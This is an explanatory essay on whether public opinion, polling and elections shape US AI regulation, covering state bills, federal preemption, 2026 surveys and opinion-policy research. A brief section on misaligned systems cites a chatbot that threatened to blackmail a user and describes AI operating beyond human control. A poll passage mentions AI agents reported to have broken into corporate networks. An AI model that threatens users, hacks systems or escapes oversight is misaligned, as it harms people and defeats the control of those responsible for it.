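# Whether public opinion and voting move AI regulation

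## What it would mean for the public to move AI regulation

AI regulation consists of the statutes, agency rules and executive orders that govern how companies build, test and use artificial intelligence systems. In the United States most of it comes from the states, because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Supporters of regulation consistently outnumbered opponents in the surveys that Dreksler, Clare and colleagues reviewed for the Brookings Institution in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (2025). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A campaigner could cite the enacted bills as proof that governments respond to public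 opinion, and a sceptic could cite the roughly 1,000 others as proof that they don't. Judging either claim requires a definition of what responding to public opinion would involve.

### Opinion, salience and the match with policy

Public opinion is the distribution of attitudes across a population, usually estimated with surveys. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn that what people think about AI differs from what they feel about it and how they act, and that survey results depend heavily on question wording, sample and timing. A survey majority for stricter rules doesn't show whether anyone will vote on that basis.

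That second matter is salience: how much an issue weighs with people against other issues, as distinct from which side they take. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets it out with a standard model of voting. A voter compares her own position *S* on each issue with a politician's position *Q*, and her regard *U* for the politician is, in the simplest version,

*U* = *a* + *B* × (*b*₁|*S*₁ − *Q*₁| + *b*₂|*S*₂ − *Q*₂| + …)

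where *a* is a constant and *B* is negative, so that regard falls as the distance grows. The *b*'s are the salience weights. They sum to one, which means that AI can gain weight with a voter only if something else, say prices or health care, loses it. She may want very strict AI rules and still give the issue a weight near zero, in which case a politician who ignores her wish loses almost nothing.

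*Who prioritises what?* (2025) notes that most surveys measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien objects that the answers mix how much people care about an issue with how far conditions are from what they want. In American data for 1973 to 2000, he found that people named the economy more often when it weakened. If more people name AI next year, AI may have come to matter more to them, its effects may have got worse, or other problems may have eased.

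Congruence is a match between a policy and what the majority wants, whatever caused it. This is a low standard, since a coin toss between two policies would meet it half the time. The economist John Matsusaka studied ten prominent issues across the 50 states and found that states had the majority's preferred policy 59 percent of the time, only nine percentage points better than random choice (Matsusaka, in *Popular Control of Public Policy*).

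Responsiveness is a stronger claim, that policy changed because opinion changed or became known. Statisticians often use the word more loosely. Their usual measure, which Matsusaka (2025) writes out, is the slope in a regression of what legislators do on what their constituents want, which shows correlation but not cause. The slope can also be steep where policy rarely matches what the majority wants. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated opinion on 39 policies state by state and found that policy tracked opinion closely, yet agreed with the majority only about half the time. Both can be true if, for instance, states tend to adopt a policy only once 65 percent of residents support it. More support then makes adoption more likely, but a policy with 55 percent support usually still fails.

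A law can match public opinion even if public opinion did not cause it to pass. Suppose that 70 percent of a state's voters want AI developers to publish safety plans, and the legislature passes a law that requires it. The sponsor copied the text from a colleague in another state. The state's one large developer already publishes such plans and wants its smaller rivals to have to do the same. The committee chair owed the sponsor a favour, and the first poll on the subject came out after the vote. The law is congruent with public opinion, but the legislators would have voted the same way if only 30 percent of voters had supported it.

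### Four routes from the public to a law

Politicians can anticipate how voters will react. Wlezien argues that when voters care about an issue, they pay more attention to what politicians do about it, which gives politicians a selfish reason to pay attention to voters. A legislator who expects to suffer for a vote changes it beforehand. This route leaves little evidence in the record because nobody has to lose an election, and it depends more than the others on how much voters care about the issue.

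Elections can also replace the politicians. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, wrote a 2026 bill, HB 286, that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A White House office wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died there. Four months after the letter, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). He plans to reintroduce the bill (Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026)). The election may therefore still change the law, though his margin alone doesn't show that he won because of AI.

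Voters in some states can decide a measure directly, though federal law offers no such vote. An initiative puts a citizens' proposal on the ballot. A referendum lets citizens who collect enough signatures force a vote on whether to uphold or repeal a law the legislature has passed. Matsusaka (2024) compared legislators' votes with their districts' votes in such referendums. Across 4,094 roll-call votes on 32 laws in nine states, legislators sided with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time. The remaining third is a rough measure of how often a direct vote could change a result, at least on laws contested enough to draw a referendum.

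Organised advocacy also works between elections, through letters, testimony, advertising and money. When a bipartisan House draft proposed in June 2026 to override state AI laws for three years, a safety group objected that it did too little against the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Companies use the same tools. In May 2026 the tech trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it. In elections, both sides can spend through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It is often hard to tell whose wishes this advocacy represents. A group's success counts as public influence only if the public wanted the same thing and its support helped the group win.

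### What else could produce a popular law

Politicians may lead public opinion. If a governor campaigns for an AI law for a year and it then passes with wide support, that support is partly due to her campaign. Page and Shapiro (1983) examined American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979 and concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion. Changes in the two matched best when the shift in opinion was large and stable and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro still cautioned against concluding that responsiveness pervades American politics. Knowing whether opinion or policy changed first helps, but it doesn't rule out a politician's influence, because she can change opinion by promoting an issue long before the legislature acts.

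A single event may move voters and lawmakers at once, since both read the same news. In November 2026, a scandal around the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia added to anger over chip sales to China and prompted a bipartisan push in Congress for stricter export controls (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any shift in public opinion during those weeks would have coincided with the push, even if it had no influence on Congress. To separate the effect of opinion from the effect of the event, a researcher needs places that experienced the same event but differed in opinion.

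Industry consent is harder to spot because a law that companies accept can look like a success for public opinion. A company that faces dozens of state laws may prefer one mild federal law to none, provided that it overrides the state laws. According to Keith, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, describes the aim as a consistent national standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. A weak bill on those terms could pass with support from both companies and voters, and people would credit public opinion for a law that passed because the companies allowed it. The cases that show whether the public has influence are those in which the majority and the industry want different things.

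### Who makes AI rules in the United States

State legislatures and governors have made most U.S. AI rules. Their laws increasingly cover frontier models, the most capable general AI models, which statutes often define by the amount of computation used to train them. A failed Utah bill set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as does the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026.

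A federal bill must get through committee, the House, the Senate and the president. Any stage at which one actor can stop a bill is called a veto point. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on its first day. Either committee can block it by not acting on it, and a bill that has not passed when a Congress ends must start again in the next one. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats by the count of Lau and colleagues. That gives them a comfortable majority in the House but leaves them four votes short of 60 in the Senate. They are also well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto.

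A bill's supporters have to win at every one of these stages, while its opponents need to win at only one. A stricter law can therefore fail despite wide and sincere public support, even if no one refutes the arguments for it. The same obstacles protect existing laws, including state AI laws that some members of Congress want to override.

The president can sign or veto bills and give orders to the executive branch, but an order is not a statute. President Trump's order of December 2025 directed the Departments of Justice and Commerce, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against state AI laws, according to the lawyers Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* notes that the order invalidated none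 of those laws. Agencies need authority from Congress. In *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, slides on the Vermont legislature's website, Sehgal (2026) finds that Congress has given the FCC no clear authority over AI development, and that the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive acts probably does not override state AI laws.

Congress can override state laws with a federal law on the same matter. This is called preemption, and it rests on the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, explains that preemption may be express, in the words of the statute, or implied by the statute's structure and purpose. Courts infer it where, for example, federal regulation already fills a field or a company could not obey both the federal and the state law.

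A federal floor overrides only weaker state laws and allows stricter ones, while a federal ceiling forbids states to go further. ChangeLab Solutions gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred new state duties on developers in several areas, and Trahan has since proposed turning that clause into a floor. Under a ceiling, a state's voters cannot get stricter rules on the matters it covers by electing new legislators, passing a ballot measure or lobbying their governor. They have to change federal law, which means getting past every veto point in Washington.

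### Which changes count as an effect

The obvious outcome is a new law, such as Connecticut's SB 5, but a state can also narrow a law it already has. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a version built on notices to consumers, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, objected that the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A count of AI laws passed would include both Colorado laws, even though the second replaced and narrowed the first.

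Any assessment of the public's influence on AI regulation should also count blocked proposals. Blocking a proposal can prevent stricter rules or keep them possible. Utah's HB 286 failed although its aim resembled what many voters tell pollsters they want. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which left states able to pass stricter rules.

Companies may also change their conduct without a new law, but they can reverse those changes on their own. Before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of its chips. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, many AI companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, while few jurisdictions have begun to make risk management a legal requirement.

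### Misaligned systems and the timing of rules

Some of the rules in dispute concern ordinary harms such as fraud or discrimination. Others concern misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims or show behaviour that their developers and users did not intend and would not accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

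A rule can act on such a system before or after deployment, meaning its use outside testing, whether inside the developer's company or through release to the public. Prevention covers rules and technical work that act before deployment, such as required testing, approval or changes to training. Correction covers action afterwards, such as a patch, retraining, withdrawal, a fine or a damages award. Many bills combine the two. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to write a safety framework that covers the decision to deploy, and to undergo a yearly audit against it. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 days on a full one. A suspension would be prevention if the model were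 still in development and correction if people were already using it.

Correction depends on someone still being able to act on the system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) covers cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

Wlezien suggests that on many issues people see a problem only when conditions are worse than they would like. A preventive rule therefore needs public support before the harm that would alarm people, and if the rule works, that harm never happens. Voters who are already angry can be counted on to support a corrective rule, but if nobody can bring an AI system back under control, their demand for one would come too late.

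## Surveys of what people want and how much they care

Four national polls asked Americans about AI in the six weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. In each poll, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats wanted more regulation or thought AI was moving too fast.

The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28. Of these, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A person can think AI is developing too quickly without wanting a law about it. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked registered voters about law directly, in a six-day survey that ended on October 5, and found that 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter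 government regulation (Reuters, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*).

ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) polled 2,545 adults on October 9–13, with a margin of error of two points. Two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 22 percent said it was doing about the right amount, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that 66 percent of people it asked in early October wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

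The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found nearly the same figure when it asked 1,320 people in June and July whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-eight percent chose "too little".

| Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 58% |
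| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to October 5 | Support stricter government regulation | a majority | 80% | 61% |
| Navigator, early October | Want more regulation | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 9–13 | Federal government is not doing enough | two-thirds | 80% | 54% |

The party gap ranges from 13 to 26 points, but neither party's supporters came out against regulation on any question. The figures for independents are less reliable because the groups are small. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) first reported that 72 percent of the 115 independents in its February and March survey said "too little". Its later release on the same survey reports 61 percent of 162 independents.

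These majorities combine people with different fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the film *Terminator* (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent a high risk to many jobs, and 33 percent a high risk of human extinction. A legislature could therefore respond to the demand for regulation with a law on jobs or fraud, without addressing misaligned systems.

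People also disagree on who should write the rules. Annenberg found that 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent wanted the states to, and 33 percent weren't sure. This suggests many Americans have no settled view on preemption, which has taken up much of the fight in Congress. When Navigator let people pick three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts outside government and the industry.

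### Before and after the summer's incidents

In the October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62 percent of voters said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. The share was roughly the same in August 2025, before the press reported in 2026 that AI agents had broken into corporate computer networks. In May 2023, 61 percent of Americans told the same pollster that AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), though the wording of the question may have differed.

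The incidents may have made people more worried even if answers to this question stayed flat, because it measures only whether people think something *could* happen. A voter who thought so in 2025 and is far more worried now would give the same answer both times. The people most open to the idea had probably accepted it already. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67 percent expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people could not ultimately control.

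General attitudes to AI got worse, but much of that happened before the summer. The Napolitan News Service (2026) has asked registered voters three times whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. In July 2025, 48 percent said good and 28 percent said bad. By March 2026, each answer had 39 percent. Opinion on data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, also worsened early. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which the public was evenly split on them, and describes later opinion as outright opposition.

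Support for regulating AI has risen modestly. The share of Annenberg respondents who answered "too little" rose from 65 percent in February and March to 68 percent in June and July, but with two samples of about 1,300 people, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. Navigator's figure rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026, with the largest increase among Democrats. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* put support for more regulation in December at 63 percent among Democrats and 59 percent among Republicans. By October those figures were 74 and 61 percent. If the incidents alone had caused the rise, Republican support would probably have grown by more than two points, since Republicans saw the same news. Some Democrats may have been following their party's candidates, who were campaigning against data centers during those months.

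The largest change was in how highly people prioritize AI. Navigator also asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI was 7 percent in December 2025, 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, the largest growth of any issue that Navigator tested in 2026. Anyone who added AI to their five had to drop another issue, which makes this a fair measure of salience. Most of the rise came after August, when people were hearing about both AI incidents and the election campaign, and the effects of the two can't be separated in these figures.

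### Why AI rates high and ranks low

After the midterm elections, each side of the AI debate could cite a poll that seemed to support its view of how much voters cared. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 percent of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same total, 56 percent, but describes the question as being about both AI and data centers. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, instead cites an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena in which less than 1 percent called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote. It also cites a Gallup poll in which AI ranked tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

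These figures can all be right because the pollsters asked different kinds of questions. NBC asked voters to rate an issue on a scale, so a voter could call data centers a major factor and say the same about prices, corruption and health care. The Times/Siena poll allowed one answer, so it recorded only each voter's top issue.

Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) shows how freely people give high ratings. Pew asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. AI ranked eleventh, with 44 percent calling it very important, compared with 84 percent for the economy. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. Supporters of Democratic candidates gave that rating to about nine issues and supporters of Republican candidates to about seven. This explains part of the party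 gap on AI, which 54 percent of the Democratic group and 34 percent of the Republican group called very important. The groups were closer in how they ranked AI, which came ninth among Democrats and twelfth among Republicans.

AI's rank of "tenth of 11" in Gallup's poll also comes from ratings, which Gallup's analysts sorted afterwards. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports that Gallup telephoned 1,057 registered voters on October 1–19. Half called the economy extremely important to their vote, and half said the same of healthcare. Gallup's own account, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), lists those two and the Iran war as the leading concerns. About 40 percent gave the top rating to immigration and 29 percent to climate change, which came last. If the order follows that rating, then even in tenth place, AI was extremely important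 to somewhere between 29 and 40 percent of voters.

| Poll | What people had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | Rate it as a factor in their vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major |
| Pew, autumn | Rate each of 16 issues | 44% very important, 11th |
| Gallup, October | Rate each of 11 issues | 10th |
| Navigator, October | Choose five issues | 21% chose it |
| Times/Siena, October | Name the most important issue | Under 1% |

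A voter who cares most about prices, then health care, then corruption, and ranks AI eighth can honestly call data centers a major factor and tell Pew that AI is very important. She can also leave AI out of her five issues for Navigator and name prices to the Times. Headlines can overstate answers like hers. The subtitle of Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says a majority of voters called data centers "a top issue" for them, but the exit poll shows only that a majority called them an important factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) is more careful, describing them as a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

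The Times/Siena figure, by contrast, understates how much voters care about AI, because it counts only the issue each voter considers most important. If every voter ranked AI second behind the economy, AI would still score zero. The best measures make people choose between issues but record more than their first choice. Navigator's list of five does this, as does the "maxdiff" method, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least important items from short lists so that an analyst can rank a long one. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) used maxdiff in March 2026 and ranked AI thirtieth of 40 issues, but found that it was gaining importance faster than any other. Both measures put AI well below the economy and rising quickly.

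An issue's rank is only part of what matters to a politician. In Wlezien's voting model, an issue's weight counts only to the extent that one candidate stands closer to the voter on it than the other. A low-weight issue can therefore decide a vote when the candidates differ sharply on it and hardly at all on anything else. Even a high-weight issue has no effect if the voter sees no difference between the candidates, as is the case for many voters on AI in general. The October ABC poll asked which party people trusted to do a better job on 13 subjects. On AI, 26 percent chose the Democrats, 19 percent the Republicans and 49 percent neither, the highest share for "neither" on any of the 13. People who want strict AI rules but trust neither party to write them have no obvious way to vote for such rules.

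Pew found that 61 percent of voters dislike political leaders who support building data centers nearby (43 percent a lot and 18 percent a little), while only 8 percent like such leaders. This makes it risky for a politician to back a local data center, but voters won't necessarily punish a vote against safety testing. A household that blames a data center for its power bill may have no view on how developers should test frontier models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stand for a wider fear of being replaced by AI. CBS found some support for this. Voters who thought AI does more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Legislators still can't learn from the exit-poll question which worry brought a voter to the polls.

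People also answer exit polls after they have chosen a candidate. According to Cato, voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor were more likely to have backed the Democrat. Some may have switched because of the issue, but others were going to vote for the Democrat anyway and had spent months hearing why data centers mattered.

### Wording and sponsors

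Small differences in a poll question's wording can nearly halve the share of people who report concern. Reuters/Ipsos asked voters whether AI *could* get out of control and risk humanity's future, and 62 percent agreed. About a week later, ABC asked adults how high the risk of human extinction was, and 33 percent called it high. The polls covered slightly different populations, but the obvious reason for the gap is that the first question was about whether a catastrophe is possible and the second was about how likely it is. A person who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe can sincerely answer yes to the first and decline to call the risk high in the second. Quoting both results therefore gives a better picture of how many Americans fear human extinction from AI than quoting either alone.

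The answers a poll offers also affect its results. ABC and AP-NORC each asked which party people trusted more on AI and let them answer "neither" or "both equally". In the ABC poll, 6 percent said both equally and 49 percent said neither. In the AP-NORC poll, nearly 20 percent said both equally and 39 percent said neither. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in the two weeks between the polls. Many people probably have no firm view and pick whichever noncommittal answer the layout makes easier.

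Another concern is that groups with a stake in AI policy pay for much of the polling on it. After the election, Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, released its own exit poll by Hart Research, which gave Democrats a 21-point advantage with battleground voters on AI data centers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, which argues for stronger AI policy, surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states in February 2026 and reported the results in *New Polling* (2026), under a full headline stating that battleground voters want AI guardrails. Such polls can be technically sound, but the sponsor chooses the subject and wording and can withhold disappointing results.

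A poll's sponsor seems to make little difference to whether people say they want more or less regulation. Navigator, which helps progressives with their messages, worded its earlier question to favour a yes, asking about more regulation "to limit its potential negative impact on society". It found 60 percent support then and 66 percent in October. Annenberg, using even-handed wording, found 65 and 68 percent in the months between. Sponsors can influence answers more on specific proposals, where most people have no opinion until the pollster describes the proposal.

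### When safety has a price

Most of the questions so far ask about regulation without mentioning a drawback, but some polls do mention one. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach, to manage risks, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. In Fox's May 2026 poll, 77 percent said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and most put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Both options in the December question sound reasonable, but few people want to reject the word "careful".

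Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested the trade-off with a conjoint experiment, a method that makes it harder for respondents to spot which answer would make them look good. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Each person saw pairs of invented regulatory proposals and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies did the regulating, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a proposal.

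Putting safety first raised that chance by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either other feature. That corresponds to roughly 56 percent for safety-first proposals and 44 percent for innovation-first ones, a clear preference but far smaller than Fox's eight in ten. The method explains part of the difference. If Lundgren and Tallberg drew each proposal's features independently, half the pairs had the same objective on both sides, which pulled both figures toward 50 percent. In the other pairs, the safety-first proposal would have won by about 62 to 38. Many people who say they want caution will evidently accept an innovation-first proposal if they like the rest of it or don't give the objective much weight.

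Americans in the experiment preferred safety to innovation, and government authority to self-regulation by companies. They had no clear preference between national and international rules. Left-right ideology made no difference to these choices. People who saw AI as risky and unpredictable favoured safety more strongly, while those with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs favoured it less strongly. If legislators mostly hear from this second group, they may underestimate how much the public wants safety put first. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that US policy, with its emphasis on innovation and market-led governance, is the least consistent with what citizens want. Their conclusion is about how closely policy matches public opinion, and it rests on responses to hypothetical proposals that didn't require respondents to give anything up.

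None of these questions shows whether people want developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it. The closest evidence is a large survey in which battleground voters overwhelmingly favoured a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test for AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. Voters could have supported the test either as a condition of release or as a check on products already in use. In Navigator's survey, 33 percent of respondents included a new agency "similar to the Food and Drug Administration", which decides whether drugs may go on sale, among the three bodies they trusted most. But they were choosing a regulator and may not have been thinking about approval before release. A majority for "more regulation" therefore can't be counted as a majority for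 preventing harm over correcting it afterwards.

### What local officials think

Officials' own views matter because a politician who already agrees with the public needs no pressure from it. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected county, municipal and township officials, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT came out. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43 to 68 percent, while among Democrats it rose from 75 to 84 percent.

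By 2023, local officials of both parties supported regulation at least as widely as the public did in the 2026 polls. The surveys asked different questions three years apart, but there is no sign in the results that local politicians are more hostile to AI rules than their voters. Hatz and colleagues also found that 72 percent of the officials thought the country would benefit from regulation to ensure that deployed AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Only 30 percent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52 percent did not. Officials who feel uninformed might favour regulation in principle but still rely on whoever brings them a draft bill or a list of objections.

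The survey left out state legislators and members of Congress, who write most of the laws at issue and hear far more from companies. The officials' support also jumped after the release of ChatGPT, so they may agree with the public because both reacted to the release, rather than because of public pressure.

The autumn polls also cannot show whether voters influenced anyone in power. President Trump announced that six leading AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety principles, with no stated penalty for ignoring them. Shortly afterward, the Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 57 percent of voters thought his administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, or at all. Trump's announcement may have been a response to worried voters or an attempt to head off the stricter law that most of them wanted, and the poll results would look the same either way. To learn whether public opinion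 changes what governments do, researchers have to compare opinion with the decisions of many legislatures, or change what legislators know about it and watch how they act.

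## Statistical studies of opinion and policy

Researchers can't tell from a single law whether public opinion caused it, because too much else happens around its passage. Political scientists therefore collect hundreds of laws and proposals, find a survey result for each, and look for a pattern. American studies mostly find that governments are more likely to adopt a policy when more people support it, but they disagree about how much of that pattern is due to public opinion.

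### Matching opinions to policies

One method follows a single policy over time. The researcher finds a survey question that pollsters asked at least twice in the same words, then checks whether the answers changed and whether policy changed in the same direction. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, used this method to conclude that opinion affects policy more than policy affects opinion. An advantage of the method is that a country's constitution and political culture usually stay much the same between two surveys, so they are unlikely to explain a change in policy.

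But it only works if opinion changes, which is uncommon. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, counted 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58 percent of them, opinion never moved by as much as six percentage points, the smallest change they could confidently distinguish from sampling error. Of the 556 changes of six points or more, 44 percent were smaller than ten points.

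By that standard, opinion on AI regulation has hardly changed. The six-point rise in Navigator's polls would just reach Page and Shapiro's threshold, and the three-point rise in Annenberg's would not. The issue's salience changed much more in 2026, but this method measures only which side people take.

Page and Shapiro's later work also makes it harder to tell whether the public was leading policymakers or following them. They found that television news broadcast between two surveys accounted for most short-term changes in opinion. Large shifts tended to follow statements by commentators and supposedly nonpartisan experts, and popular presidents could also move opinion. Suppose a group of well-known scientists spends a year warning about AI on television, the public becomes more worried, and Congress then passes a law. Opinion would have changed before policy did, but legislators may have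 listened only to the scientists.

Researchers can also compare places, as Lax and Phillips did for the 50 states on subjects that included abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. This is difficult because national polls include very few people from small states. A survey of 1,500 Americans would include two or three residents of Wyoming.

A technique called multilevel regression with poststratification gets around this. The researcher first uses the whole national sample to estimate how support varies by state and with traits such as age and education. The researcher then weights those estimates by the number of people of each type in each state, taken from census figures. If 70 percent of young graduates and 50 percent of everyone else support a rule, and young graduates make up 30 percent of a state's adults, the estimate for that state, before any adjustment for local differences,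 is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50, or 56 percent.

Using such estimates, Lax and Phillips found that policy tracks opinion closely but matches the majority view only about half the time. The link held after they controlled for other influences, and matches were more common on salient issues.

State institutions may also matter. Matsusaka, in *Institutions and Popular Control of Public Policy*, found that congruence on his ten issues was roughly 17 to 19 percent higher in states that allow citizens' initiatives. Legislators may be more careful where voters can bypass them. But many of these states are in the West, and they may differ from others in ways that also bring policy closer to opinion.

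All these comparisons need a survey question, and pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news. If governments respond more to opinion on prominent issues, studies that rely on existing polls will overstate how responsive governments are overall. The sociologist Paul Burstein tried to avoid this problem by drawing a random sample of policy proposals, including ones that no pollster would have chosen. One reviewer concluded that the results strengthen the case that opinion does not affect policy on every issue and, where it does, does not fully determine it. Pollsters probably never asked specifically about most of the state AI bills introduced in 2025, so findings about prominent issues may not apply to them.

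### Whose opinion counts

The studies so far treat the public as one group. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, asked whether governments respond to some people more than others. Their database covered 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002, according to The Journalist's Resource. In simplified form, their test was a regression:

*P* = *a* + *b*₁*M* + *b*₂*R* + *b*₃*G* + *e*

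For each issue, *P* is whether the government adopted the policy, *M* is support among middle-income people, *R* is support among the rich, and *G* is a summary of interest groups' positions. The term *e* covers everything else. Each *b* is an estimate of one group's influence when the others' views are held constant. Gilens and Page found that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none.

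A middle-income voter may get most of what she wants without having any independent influence, simply because rich people want it too. Policy is then congruent with her opinion without being responsive to it. The regression is meant to separate congruence from responsiveness, which is difficult when the groups usually agree.

If rich and middle-income majorities agree on 90 of 100 proposals, a government that listens only to the rich will make the same decisions on those 90 as one that listens only to middle-income people. Only the other ten provide evidence about which group a government follows.

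Suppose the government does what the groups want on 54 of the 90 proposals where they agree, and sides with the rich on six of the ten where they disagree.

| | Both groups agree (90) | They disagree (10) | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Middle-income | 54 | 4 | 58 |

The rich won six of the ten disputed decisions, but if two of those six had gone the other way, middle-income people would have led by the same margin. If the government had decided each proposal by coin toss, the rich would have had a 38 percent chance of winning at least six.

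When two groups' views are correlated, it is harder to estimate each group's influence precisely, even with a large sample. If the correlation is *r*, the variance of each estimate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*²). If each group supports half of all proposals and they agree on 90 percent, *r* is 0.8 and the factor is about 2.8. By this simple calculation, 1,779 issues would give about as precise an estimate as 640 issues on which the groups' views were uncorrelated. If surveys also measure one group's opinion less accurately, some of that group's influence will tend to appear in the estimate for the other.

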